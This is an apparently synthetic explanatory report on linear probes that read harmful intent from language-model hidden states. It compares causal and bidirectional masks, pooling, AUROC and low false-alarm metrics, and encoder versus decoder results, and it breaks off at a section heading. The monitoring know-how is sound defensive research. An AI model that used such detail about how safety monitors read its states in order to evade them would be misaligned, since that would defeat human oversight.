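# Where Language Models Represent Harmful Intent under Causal and Bidirectional Attention

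## Attention masks, hidden states and linear probes

Harmful-intent probing detects dangerous requests to a language model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers the model computes while processing a request, rather than the words an ordinary content filter uses, and turns them into a score for how likely the request is to be harmful. Probes add little processing time because the model has to compute these numbers anyway. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports about 4 milliseconds of extra time per request. Safety researchers also hope that probes will catch requests that a model is about to answer when it should refuse.

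A model computes a separate list of numbers for each piece of the text at each stage of processing, so anyone building a probe has to choose which lists to read. A good choice depends partly on the attention mask, which determines which parts of the text can affect each list. Chatbots that write from left to right use a different mask from models built to classify text.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

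A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the transformer, for machine translation, with stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that Llorente-Saguer probed, has 24 layers and vectors of 896 numbers.

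The hidden state h(i, l) is the model's vector for the token at position i after layer l, and h(i, 0) is the vector before the first layer. A 15-token prompt in a 24-layer model therefore produces 15 × 25 = 375 hidden states, and a probe could read any of them. Many papers call these vectors the residual stream because each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it.

Each layer has two steps. Attention mixes information from different positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Information about one token can therefore reach another token's position only through attention, so the mask controls which tokens can influence each vector.

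### How a mask works

For every position, the attention step computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from the hidden state. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key length d. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the mask M included, and all positions stacked into matrices, the formula is:

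Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The entry M(i, j) is 0 if position i may use position j, and −∞ if it may not. Since e to the power −∞ is zero, a forbidden position gets a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the attention scores from position 2 to positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3. With no mask, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the mask forbids position 3, they become 0.27, 0.73 and 0. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, warns against the easy mistake of setting the forbidden score to 0 instead of −∞. In this example, position 3 would then keep 9% of the weight, so position 2 would still receive information from it.

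This report covers two attention masks. Under causal attention, M(i, j) is −∞ whenever j is greater than i, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Under bidirectional attention, every entry of M is 0, so each position can use the whole text. Each model applies the same mask in every layer. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, uses the term "fully-visible" for the bidirectional mask and classifies model designs by the masks they use. The table extends that classification to diffusion language models.

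| Design | Examples | What a position can use |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BERT | The whole text |
| Decoder | Llama, Qwen | Itself and earlier positions |
| Encoder-decoder | T5 | Input positions: the whole input. Output positions: the whole input, themselves and earlier output |
| Prefix language model | A variant tested in the T5 paper | Prefix positions: the whole prefix. Later positions: themselves and everything earlier |
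| Diffusion language model | LLaDA, Dream | Usually the whole text, including places still to fill |

An encoder turns text into vectors for tasks such as classification. A decoder writes text one token at a time, and Singh notes that nearly all of today's leading models are decoders. A diffusion language model starts with blank placeholders and fills them in over several steps. Papers call these placeholders "masked tokens", but they are unrelated to the attention mask.

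### The chat template

Before a chat model receives a conversation, software wraps each message in fixed tokens that mark whose message it is and where it ends. The pattern of these tokens is called the chat template. To the model, a chat is still a single sequence of tokens to continue, as Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains. The example below uses a format derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an early attempt to standardise such templates.

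Take the request "How do I kill a Python process", which is harmless in spite of its verb. If each word is one token, the model receives 15 tokens:

| Position | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens a turn | Pre-instruction |
| 2 | The role name "user" | Pre-instruction |
| 3 | A line break | Pre-instruction |
| 4–9 | How, do, I, kill, a, Python | User's text |
| 10 | process | User's text, last token |
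| 11 | A marker that ends the turn | Post-instruction |
| 12 | A line break | Post-instruction |
| 13 | A marker that opens a turn | Post-instruction |
| 14 | The role name "assistant" | Post-instruction |
| 15 | A line break | Post-instruction, last token of the prompt |

Positions 10 and 15 matter most in research on decoders. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, named them t_inst and t_post-inst and compared their hidden states. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, read the same pair in 15 models, because every template has both. A decoder computes the first token of its reply from the last layer's hidden state at position 15.

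Comparing models requires care because the last token of the prompt differs between them. One Mistral template in the Hugging Face guide ends with only a marker closing the instruction. Qwen3's template ends with an empty reasoning block when the user turns reasoning mode off. Base models, which have had no chat training, have no template, so Llorente-Saguer ran the main comparison of base and chat models on prompts without a template.

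Diffusion language models use the same kind of wrapping. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of LLaDA and Dream, and in both, the tokens that open the assistant's turn follow the user's text. Dream's template begins with a default system message ("You are a helpful assistant."). Positions 10 and 15 therefore have counterparts in these models, although a different mask may change what the hidden states there contain.

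### Linear probes and pooling

A linear probe computes one number from a hidden state:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe labels a request harmful if the score is above zero or another chosen threshold. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples without changing the model. If the probe separates new examples well, the property is linearly readable at that position and layer. A larger classifier could compute harmfulness from traces of the words, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model.

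Logistic regression is a common way to find w. A simpler way is to average the hidden states of the harmful examples, average those of the harmless ones, and take the direction from the second average to the first:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (0, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and w is (0.6, 0.8). The point halfway between the averages has w·h = 0.1, so b = −0.1 puts the boundary there. A new request with hidden state (2, 1) has w·h = 2.0, so it counts as harmful. The two methods can produce nearly the same direction. With 100 examples per class, Mishra and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.999 (1 would mean identical) between the two directions at position t_inst.

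In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute the success of linear probes in deep nonlinear networks to the architecture. Parts of the attention step, and the final step that turns a hidden state into scores for the next token, are linear maps. They prove that any feature a model reads out through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. Because the proof assumes a linear readout, it explains why probes succeed on features read out this way but doesn't establish whether harmfulness is one of them.

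A request has many tokens and a detector needs one score, so the researcher has to combine positions or choose one. This is pooling. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, describe the usual options:

- First-token pooling takes the vector at the start, much as BERT classifiers use a special classification token.
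- Last-token pooling takes the vector at the end.
- Mean pooling averages all positions, which can dilute the few tokens that matter.
- Attention pooling learns how much weight each position should get.

Llorente-Saguer used another option, max pooling, which takes the largest value of each of the roughly 896 numbers across all positions. The first number in the resulting vector may come from position 4 and the second from position 9, so a probe on it may detect harm very well without showing where in the text the signal is. Mean pooling has this problem to a lesser degree, because the score of the averaged vector equals the average of the scores at each position and can be traced back to them.

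### AUROC and the 1% threshold

The most common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one, so for monitors researchers report the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmful requests the probe catches when the threshold lets it flag 1% of harmless ones.

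Two probes can have nearly the same AUROC but catch very different shares of harmful requests when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a test might contain 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Probe A ranks 90 of the harmful requests above every harmless one and the other 10 above only 40 harmless requests each. Its AUROC is (90 × 100 + 10 × 40) / 10,000 = 0.94. Probe B ranks only 30 harmful requests above every harmless one. It ranks the other 70 below eight alarming-sounding harmless requests and above the remaining 92, for an AUROC of (30 × 100 + 70 × 92) / 10,000 = 0.944. If each probe is allowed one false alarm, A catches 90% of the harmful requests and B catches 30%.

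Real detectors show the same pattern. ShieldGemma, Google's 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 in Llorente-Saguer's tests but caught 30.4% of harmful requests at 1% FPR. Averaged over 12 models, a mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6% at the same FPR, while a probe optimised for ranking had an AUROC only 0.007 higher, at 0.982, but caught 79.7%, about nine percentage points more.

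The second measure is closer to what an operator cares about. Even at 1% FPR, a service that gets a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, would have almost 10,000 daily false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) treats low false-alarm rates as the most relevant for deployment. But the measure is fragile. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the result depended on the seven or eight that scored highest.

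A threshold chosen on one dataset also does not carry over safely to another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this failure for harm probes, which flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful in an independent set of prompts.

### What "intent" means, and what a probe can establish

In this literature, "intent" is a label on a request, usually taken from the dataset that supplied the request. Llorente-Saguer labeled prompts as harmful if they came from AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, which are collections of harmful requests, and as harmless if they came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. Mishra and colleagues also took labels from the source, and let a reworded request keep the label of the original. These labels don't record why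 a person would make a request, so the same sentence gets the same label whether a toxicologist or a poisoner types it.

Labelling prompts by source also has a practical risk: a probe can learn to tell the sources apart instead of detecting harmful intent. All AdvBench prompts end in a full stop, and most Alpaca prompts do not. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, and stripped the punctuation before probing.

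Even with clean labels, a linear probe that can read harmfulness from hidden states does not show that the model uses that information. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harm probes on OLMo, an open model, reached an AUROC of about 0.9 at the earliest training checkpoints, including near random initialisation, when the network had learned almost nothing it could use. The likely explanation, according to the post, is that a few words distinguish the classes and even untrained hidden states preserve which words are present.

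Llorente-Saguer's geometric results support the same conclusion. Max pooling and last-token pooling gave harm directions about 73° apart in the same models, and both separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC under max pooling by at most 0.02. Because the two directions differ so much, at most one could be the single harm feature, and good detection does not show which, if either, the model relies on.

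A failed linear probe also does not prove that a position lacks the information. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division in modular arithmetic. In runs where the model got about 95% of answers right, a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. The model used information that the hidden states held in a form the linear probe could not recover. To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the hidden state along it and see whether the output changes, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness and refusal.

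## What each mask lets a position know

The mask alone partly determines where to probe. Unlike an encoder, a decoder has some positions that cannot hold any information about the request, whatever the model has learned.

### Causal attention

Under causal attention, the hidden state h(i, l) depends only on tokens 1 to i, at every layer. Pakniyat (2026) proves this layer by layer in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …*, a control-theory paper on decoders. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position. Attention at position i then mixes vectors from positions 1 to i only, and the other steps work on one position at a time. So if the vectors entering a layer contain nothing from later tokens, neither do the vectors leaving it, and the same holds for each layer after that.

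With a causal mask, extra layers still give a position no information about later tokens. Position 5 can attend to position 4's vector at any layer, but that vector contains no information about token 6 either.

The earlier request, "How do I kill a Python process", and the request "How do I kill a noisy neighbour" each have 15 tokens when placed in the same chat template with one token per word, and they differ only at positions 9 and 10.

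| Position | Token | Causal attention | Bidirectional attention, after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Template | Same state for every request | Can reflect the whole prompt |
| 4–8 | How, do, I, kill, a | Same state for these two requests | Can reflect the whole prompt |
| 9 | Python / noisy | Can reflect the request except its last word | Can reflect the whole prompt |
| 10 | process / neighbour | Can reflect the whole request | Can reflect the whole prompt |
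| 11–15 | Template | Can reflect the whole request and the template so far | Can reflect the whole prompt |

A probe on a decoder must give these two requests the same score at positions 1 to 8. At positions 1 to 3 it gives every request the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 (a tie counts as half). A higher AUROC at those three positions points to a fault in the experiment, such as a different system message for each class.

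Between positions 4 and 9, a probe can do no better than the best possible classifier that reads only the text so far. The probe's accuracy can still be well above chance. If most harmful prompts in a dataset open with "Write a tutorial" and most harmless ones don't, a probe could tell many of them apart before the subject of the request appears.

Position 10 is the first that can reflect the whole request, and position 15 is the first that can reflect the whole prompt. The template tokens between them are the same for every request, so they add nothing about its content, although the marker at position 11 shows that the request has ended. Both positions have access to the same request, so the differences Zhao and colleagues find between the information at positions 10 and 15 come from what the model has learned to compute there.

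Some decoders use a narrower mask in some layers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3-4B use a sliding window, which limits each position to recent tokens. Information from the start of a long prompt then reaches the last token through the five full-attention layers or in several shorter steps.

### Bidirectional attention

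With a bidirectional mask, h(i, 0) still depends only on the token at position i, but after one layer, h(i, 1) can depend on every token in the text, even when i is the first position.

BERT classifiers can use a special token at the start of the text because bidirectional attention lets that token attend to everything after it. In a decoder, the same token would have the same hidden state for every input, so first-token pooling would be useless. Diffusion language models usually have a bidirectional mask, so even the template tokens before the request can carry information about it.

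The mask also matters when a word's meaning depends on what follows. If "Python process" follows "kill", a decoder computes the state at "kill" without those later words, so only later positions can reflect the harmless reading. An encoder can represent that reading at "kill" itself.

### A ten-token example

To see how the mask affects pooling, suppose a text has ten tokens, where token k carries a "harm" signal of 1 and the others carry 0. If a single attention layer gives equal weight to every position the mask allows, each position ends up with the average of the signals at those positions.

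Under causal attention, position i holds 1/i if i is at least k, and 0 otherwise. The last position always holds 0.1. Under bidirectional attention, every position holds 0.1.

| Token with the signal | Causal, last position | Causal, maximum | Causal, mean | Bidirectional, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.293 | 0.1 |
| k = 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.1 |
| k = 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.1 |
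| k = 9 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.1 |
| k = 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With mean pooling under a causal mask, the same signal counts about nine times as much at token 2 as at token 9, because nine positions can attend to token 2 and only two can attend to token 9. Max pooling also favours early signals.

Under causal attention, pooling can rank a harmless request above a harmful one. Suppose the harmless request has a weak signal of 0.3 at token 2, perhaps from an alarming verb, and the harmful one has a full signal of 1 at token 9. The harmless request then scores higher with both mean pooling (0.058 against 0.021) and max pooling (0.15 against 0.11). The harmful request scores higher at the last position (0.1 against 0.03), and at every position under bidirectional attention.

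Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, found the same weakness in Mistral-7B, a decoder. They averaged its last-layer hidden states to judge which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. This worked well when the two candidates differed in the first half, but poorly when they had similar openings and differed in the second half, because the early positions made both look like good matches.

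The example leaves out several features of real models:

- **Residual connections.** In a real model, token k also keeps its own signal. With that included, the causal means become 0.293 for k = 2 and 0.121 for k = 9, and the ratio falls from about 9 to 2.4. Under bidirectional attention, position k holds 1.1 and the others 0.1, so a probe that reads each position could locate the word.
- **Learned weights.** Real attention is not uniform. If the last position gave 90% of its weight to token k, it would hold 0.9 of the signal wherever k was. It could also give that token almost no weight.
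- **Depth.** With a second uniform layer and no residual connections, the last position holds the average of all the first-layer results, which is 0.193 for k = 2 and 0.021 for k = 9. Last-token pooling then has the same bias as mean pooling. Under bidirectional attention the value stays at 0.1.

The example also puts all the harm in one token. But in "kill a noisy neighbour" the harm comes from a combination of words, so the model has to compute it before any position can represent it.

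### Prefix masks

A prefix mask is bidirectional over the prompt and causal over the reply. If the prompt has m tokens, position j can use every position up to j or m, whichever is larger (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Intermittent Semi-working Mask*). With the 15-token prompt, positions 1 to 15 can all use the whole prompt, and position 16, the first token of the reply, can use positions 1 to 16. A probe on the opening template token could therefore work, as it could in an encoder.

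Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, call this design a non-causal decoder and describe a causal model's representation of its prompt as "inherently weaker". They note that few developers have adopted the non-causal design, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the computation that long conversations require. When the user sends a second message, the prefix grows to include it. Every earlier position can then use the new text, so the model has to recompute the whole history.

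Their alternative is bidirectional within each user message and causal within each reply. No position can use anything beyond the end of its own message, so earlier states stay fixed as new messages arrive. In simulated conversations of 20 turns and 4,000 tokens, the delay was within about a millisecond of an ordinary causal model's. But the states a probe reads from the first message can never reflect the second. If a user spreads a harmful request over several messages, only states from the later ones can reflect the full request.

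A mask can also depend on the kind of input. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, notes that Gemma's decoder uses bidirectional attention within an image.

### Repeating the prompt

An operator can get part of the effect of a bidirectional mask without changing the model by sending the prompt twice. Every token in the second copy comes after the whole first copy, so it can attend to all of it. The states in the first copy don't change, so a probe has to read the second copy to benefit.

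In the ten-token example, repeating the text brings the two causal means much closer together. Averaged over the second copy, the signal is 0.125 for k = 2 and 0.077 for k = 9, a ratio of 1.6, compared with 9 without the repetition. The first token had no information about later tokens in the first copy, but in the second copy it holds a signal of 0.09 for either value of k.

Springer and colleagues tested this directly. They wrote sets of sentences with the same first half, so in a single pass the hidden states for that half were identical. They then repeated each sentence and averaged the hidden states for only the first half of the second copy. These averages were now usually more similar when the sentences' second halves meant the same thing than when they differed in meaning. The information about the second halves must have come through the first copy.

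Repeating the prompt also helps models answer questions. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models popular in early 2025, with reasoning turned off. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Two results fit the explanation based on the causal mask. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, and the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, where a single pass processes the options without access to the question. The benefit mostly disappeared with step-by-step reasoning, probably because such reasoning often begins by restating the question, which creates a second copy.

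These experiments show that the second copy can hold more information, but none of them used a harm probe, so they do not show that it improves detection. Repetition is also not equivalent to a bidirectional mask, because the second copy attends to states that the model computed causally in the first.

Repeating the whole prompt also doubles the memory needed for stored states and quadruples the attention computation, as Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *PARTREP*. Their method repeats only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. On Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 66.9% with no repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with 15% of the tokens repeated. They observe that the last token is the least useful one to repeat, since it could already use everything before it.

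Repeating the prompt slows down a monitor that uses probes, and speed is part of what makes probes attractive. Either the model has to answer the doubled prompt, or the operator has to run the model a second time just for the probe.

### Fixed and changing states

Under causal attention, later text cannot change a position's state, so a decoder can store the position's keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them for every new token. Qasim and colleagues compared generation with and without the cache in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model produced the same 30 tokens either way, as expected if the stored keys and values stay valid.

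A monitor benefits in the same way. It can score each position as soon as the token arrives, and the score is final, so in a conversation it needs to score only the new tokens. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how serving systems already rely on this to reuse stored states across requests that begin with the same system instruction or template. A probe can't learn anything about the request from these states because they come before the user's instruction.

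The saving depends on keeping the earlier text unchanged. If an application edits the system message or drops an old turn, the model has to recompute every state after the change. Some systems avoid this by combining stored states from separate passages, but *KV-LTM* (2026) warns that the results may differ from those of a fresh run. A probe trained on ordinary states might be less accurate on combined ones.

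Under bidirectional attention, a new token can change the state at every position. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains that this rules out exact caching, and *ENTP* (2024), which generates text with an encoder, repeats the whole attention computation for each new token. To check a 1,000-token text after every token, a causal model processes 1,000 positions and a bidirectional model processes 500,500 (1 + 2 + … + 1,000). With a check every 100 tokens, the bidirectional model processes 5,500.

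The extra computation therefore matters much more for monitoring a reply as the model writes it than for screening a finished prompt, which an encoder can do in one pass. Recomputation also lets a bidirectional monitor lower the score at "kill" once "Python process" arrives. A causal monitor that keeps the highest score so far can't withdraw an alarm. To do that, it would have to give more weight to recent positions.

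### What the mask leaves open

The mask shows for certain only which information cannot reach a position. If the mask allows information through, training determines whether any reaches the position. For instance, *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) found that a model trained only with a causal mask barely improved on a language-understanding task when switched to a bidirectional one.

The last token of a decoder can use the whole text, yet last-token pooling averaged 32.5 and mean pooling 45.9 when Springer and colleagues used Mistral-7B's hidden states for a range of standard text-comparison tasks. In their sentence-matching test, adding one random token to the end of each sentence made last-token pooling fail. A chat template removes this source of noise at position 15, where the token is always the same, but not at position 10.

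Training can close the gap. After Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the model to compare texts, last-token pooling scored 64.0 and mean pooling 63.0. Repeating the text still raised the last-token score to 64.7. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the last token draws on intermediate states at earlier positions, which contain no information about the later words. The two-layer version of the ten-token example has the same problem.

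In a decoder, a chance-level result at the opening template token is not evidence about the model, because the causal mask keeps information about the request from reaching that position. In an encoder, the same result could mean that training put no information about the request there, or that the information is there but not linearly readable. A nonlinear classifier on the same hidden states could help distinguish these explanations.

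## What probes find in encoders, from grammar to harm

Researchers probed encoders for grammar years before they probed chat models for harm. Much of the early work used BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. Google trained BERT to predict masked words from the words on both sides and to judge whether one sentence follows another. In 2019, three papers measured what information about a sentence can be read from BERT's hidden states at each layer. Roughly, surface features are easiest to read in the lower layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the higher layers.

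### Surface features, grammar and meaning in BERT

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained classifiers for ten tasks on each of BERT-base's 12 layers, using the hidden state of the special classification token at the start of the text. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Type | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
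|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | Syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Singular or plural subject | Meaning | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Tense | Meaning | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
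| Two clauses swapped | Meaning | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random | Meaning | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |

The order holds only loosely. Probe accuracy peaks at layer 6 for the number of the subject, classed here as a semantic task, and at layer 9 for word order, a syntactic one. Probes identify tense with 82% accuracy after a single layer, probably because the form of the verb usually shows it.

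Relations between distant words need more layers. In a separate test, Jawahar and colleagues masked a verb and tried to predict from the model's representation at that position whether the verb should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, accuracy was 91% at layer 1 and 96% at the best layer. With one such noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", accuracy fell to 40% at layer 1 but was 76% at layer 8.

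*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probes the vectors of the words themselves instead of the first token's vector. Its method, edge probing, gives a classifier only the vectors of the words it has to label. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifier has to decide whether "toronto" is a city or a sports team from that word's vector alone, so any information from the context must already be in that vector.

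They measured depth in two ways. In one, the classifier learns how much weight to give each layer. In the other, they add layers one at a time and record the gain in score, Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l − 1). The gains give an average depth at which examples become solvable:

expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), summed over layers 1 to L

If the scores were 60 before the first layer and then 80, 85 and 86, the gains would be 20, 5 and 1, and the expected layer would be 33/26, or about 1.3.

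On the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The depths differed, however. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights concentrated on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that can be solved with shallow statistics, so that only the difficult ones need later layers. A harm dataset with many easy examples would therefore also seem to have its signal in the early layers.

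They also found syntactic information in a few layers and semantic information across nearly the whole network. Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In the "toronto" example, the classifiers favoured the city in the early layers and switched to the team only after identifying "toronto" as the thing that someone smoked. At that position, BERT can also use the later words "in the playoffs with six hits", whereas a decoder's state could reflect only "he smoked toronto".

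The third paper looked for whole parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) searched for a matrix B that makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the sentence's syntax tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, though it is right next to "was" in the sentence. Joining the words that are closest together after the probe's transformation recovers a tree. On a standard set of parsed sentences, 79.8% of the links were correct at layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% at layer 15 of BERT-large, according to Oliver's Notes, a set of online study notes. Both layers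 are about 60% of the way through the network. The same probe failed on word vectors computed without context.

Later work kept the general order but weakened the idea that each kind of information has its own layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, start from the 2019 findings and add that subsequent studies found information for a given task spread across layers, and that combining layers worked better than selecting one. The exact scores also depend on the probe. A conventional parser with as few parameters as the structural probe recovered more links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11 percentage points in English, so 79.8% was not the upper limit of what could be recovered from BERT's vectors.

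### First token or mean of tokens

Grammar probes can use the states of individual words, but a harm label applies to a whole text. Harm probes therefore need a summary of the encoder's output, usually either the first token's state or the mean of all the tokens' states.

The first token is a natural place to probe after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning trains the model to gather the information needed for the task in that token. In an untuned BERT, the only training task that directly uses that token is judging whether one sentence follows another, which may require the topic of a sentence but little of its detail. An encoder trained only to fill in masked words has no task that uses the first token as a summary.

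The table shows that a classifier could identify a word of the sentence from the first token 24.9% of the time after one layer, 69.8% after four and 42.8% after eleven. So the final layer, which classifiers usually read after fine-tuning, holds less of this information than layer 4.

Jawahar and colleagues also ran the tasks on an untrained BERT, which had random weights and the same bidirectional mask. The word-identification score stayed below 1% at every layer. Probes recovered sentence length with 91% accuracy at layer 12, better than in the trained model. Attention with random weights can therefore carry a crude property like length to the first token, but the model needs training to carry information about particular words there.

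The mean does not depend on such a transfer, because every token contributes its own state. Before the first layer, the mean reflects which words are present but almost nothing about their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have nearly the same mean. The mean's weakness is the dilution described earlier.

Neither summary is better in general. If a harm label depends mostly on vocabulary, the mean should work at any depth. If the label depends on how the words combine, some layer has to compute that combination before either summary could represent it.

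### Safe and unsafe prompts in four encoders and four decoders

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) applied one procedure to both encoders and decoders in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. The encoders were BERT-base and three embedding models (BGE-base, GTE-large and UAE-Large), which developers train further so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The decoders were TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B.

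The tests by domain used PolyGuard, a benchmark that labels prompts as safe or unsafe under the policies of eight domains, such as finance, law and education. The other English datasets were ToxiGen and a set of 5,000 prompts labelled as jailbreaks or benign. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements with subtle or disguised hate speech, so it tests for toxic content rather than harmful requests.

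For each domain they drew 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples and computed a direction at every layer with linear discriminant analysis:

w ∝ S_W⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

This is the difference between the class averages, corrected by S_W, which measures the spread within each class. Suppose the difference is (3, 4), as in the earlier example, but within each class the second number has eight times the variance of the first. The corrected direction is then (3, 0.5), because a gap in a noisier number separates the classes less reliably. They chose the layer whose direction gave the highest AUROC on 100 further examples, then trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine on that layer.

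They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe prompts flagged). These are the logistic regression results for two encoders and two decoders:

| Domain or dataset | BERT-base | GTE-large | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.947 | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Law | 0.891 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
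| Education | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.928 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| Code | 0.732 | 0.795 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Social media (messaging) | 0.697 | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| Prompt injection | 0.818 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.878 |
| ToxiGen | 0.699 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.749 |

The decoders lead in every row, but by very different amounts. The gap between BERT-base and Llama-3.2-1B is 0.043 in finance and 0.226 in code. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words of English, while recent decoders learned from far more text, including a lot of code. Training data is a simpler explanation for that pattern than the attention mask, which is the same in every domain.

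The low scores are easy to misread because F1 has no fixed chance level. If half of a test set is unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. BERT's 0.699 on ToxiGen would be only slightly better than that if the test set were balanced.

The choice of classifier also affects the encoder results. In education, switching from logistic regression to the support vector machine raised BERT-base's score from 0.836 to 0.866 and lowered Llama-3.2-1B's from 0.909 to 0.906.

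The number of training examples also affects the comparison. Ermellino and colleagues repeated the ToxiGen test with more data for one encoder, UAE-Large, and one decoder, Llama-3.2-3B. With 250 examples per class, logistic regression scored 0.729 on the encoder and 0.756 on the decoder. With 5,000 per class, it scored 0.784 on the encoder and 0.766 on the decoder, and a support vector machine scored 0.779 and 0.739. The decoders' advantage in the main results may therefore be partly that probes on them need fewer examples.

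Speed also matters when choosing a detector. Classifying the roughly 250,000 ToxiGen texts took 198 seconds with BERT-base and 751 seconds with Llama-3.2-3B. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier with 5 billion parameters, took over seven hours. The BERT probes also had a higher F1 than Granite Guardian in most domains, although they had the advantage of being trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on.

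### Depth and position in the same experiment

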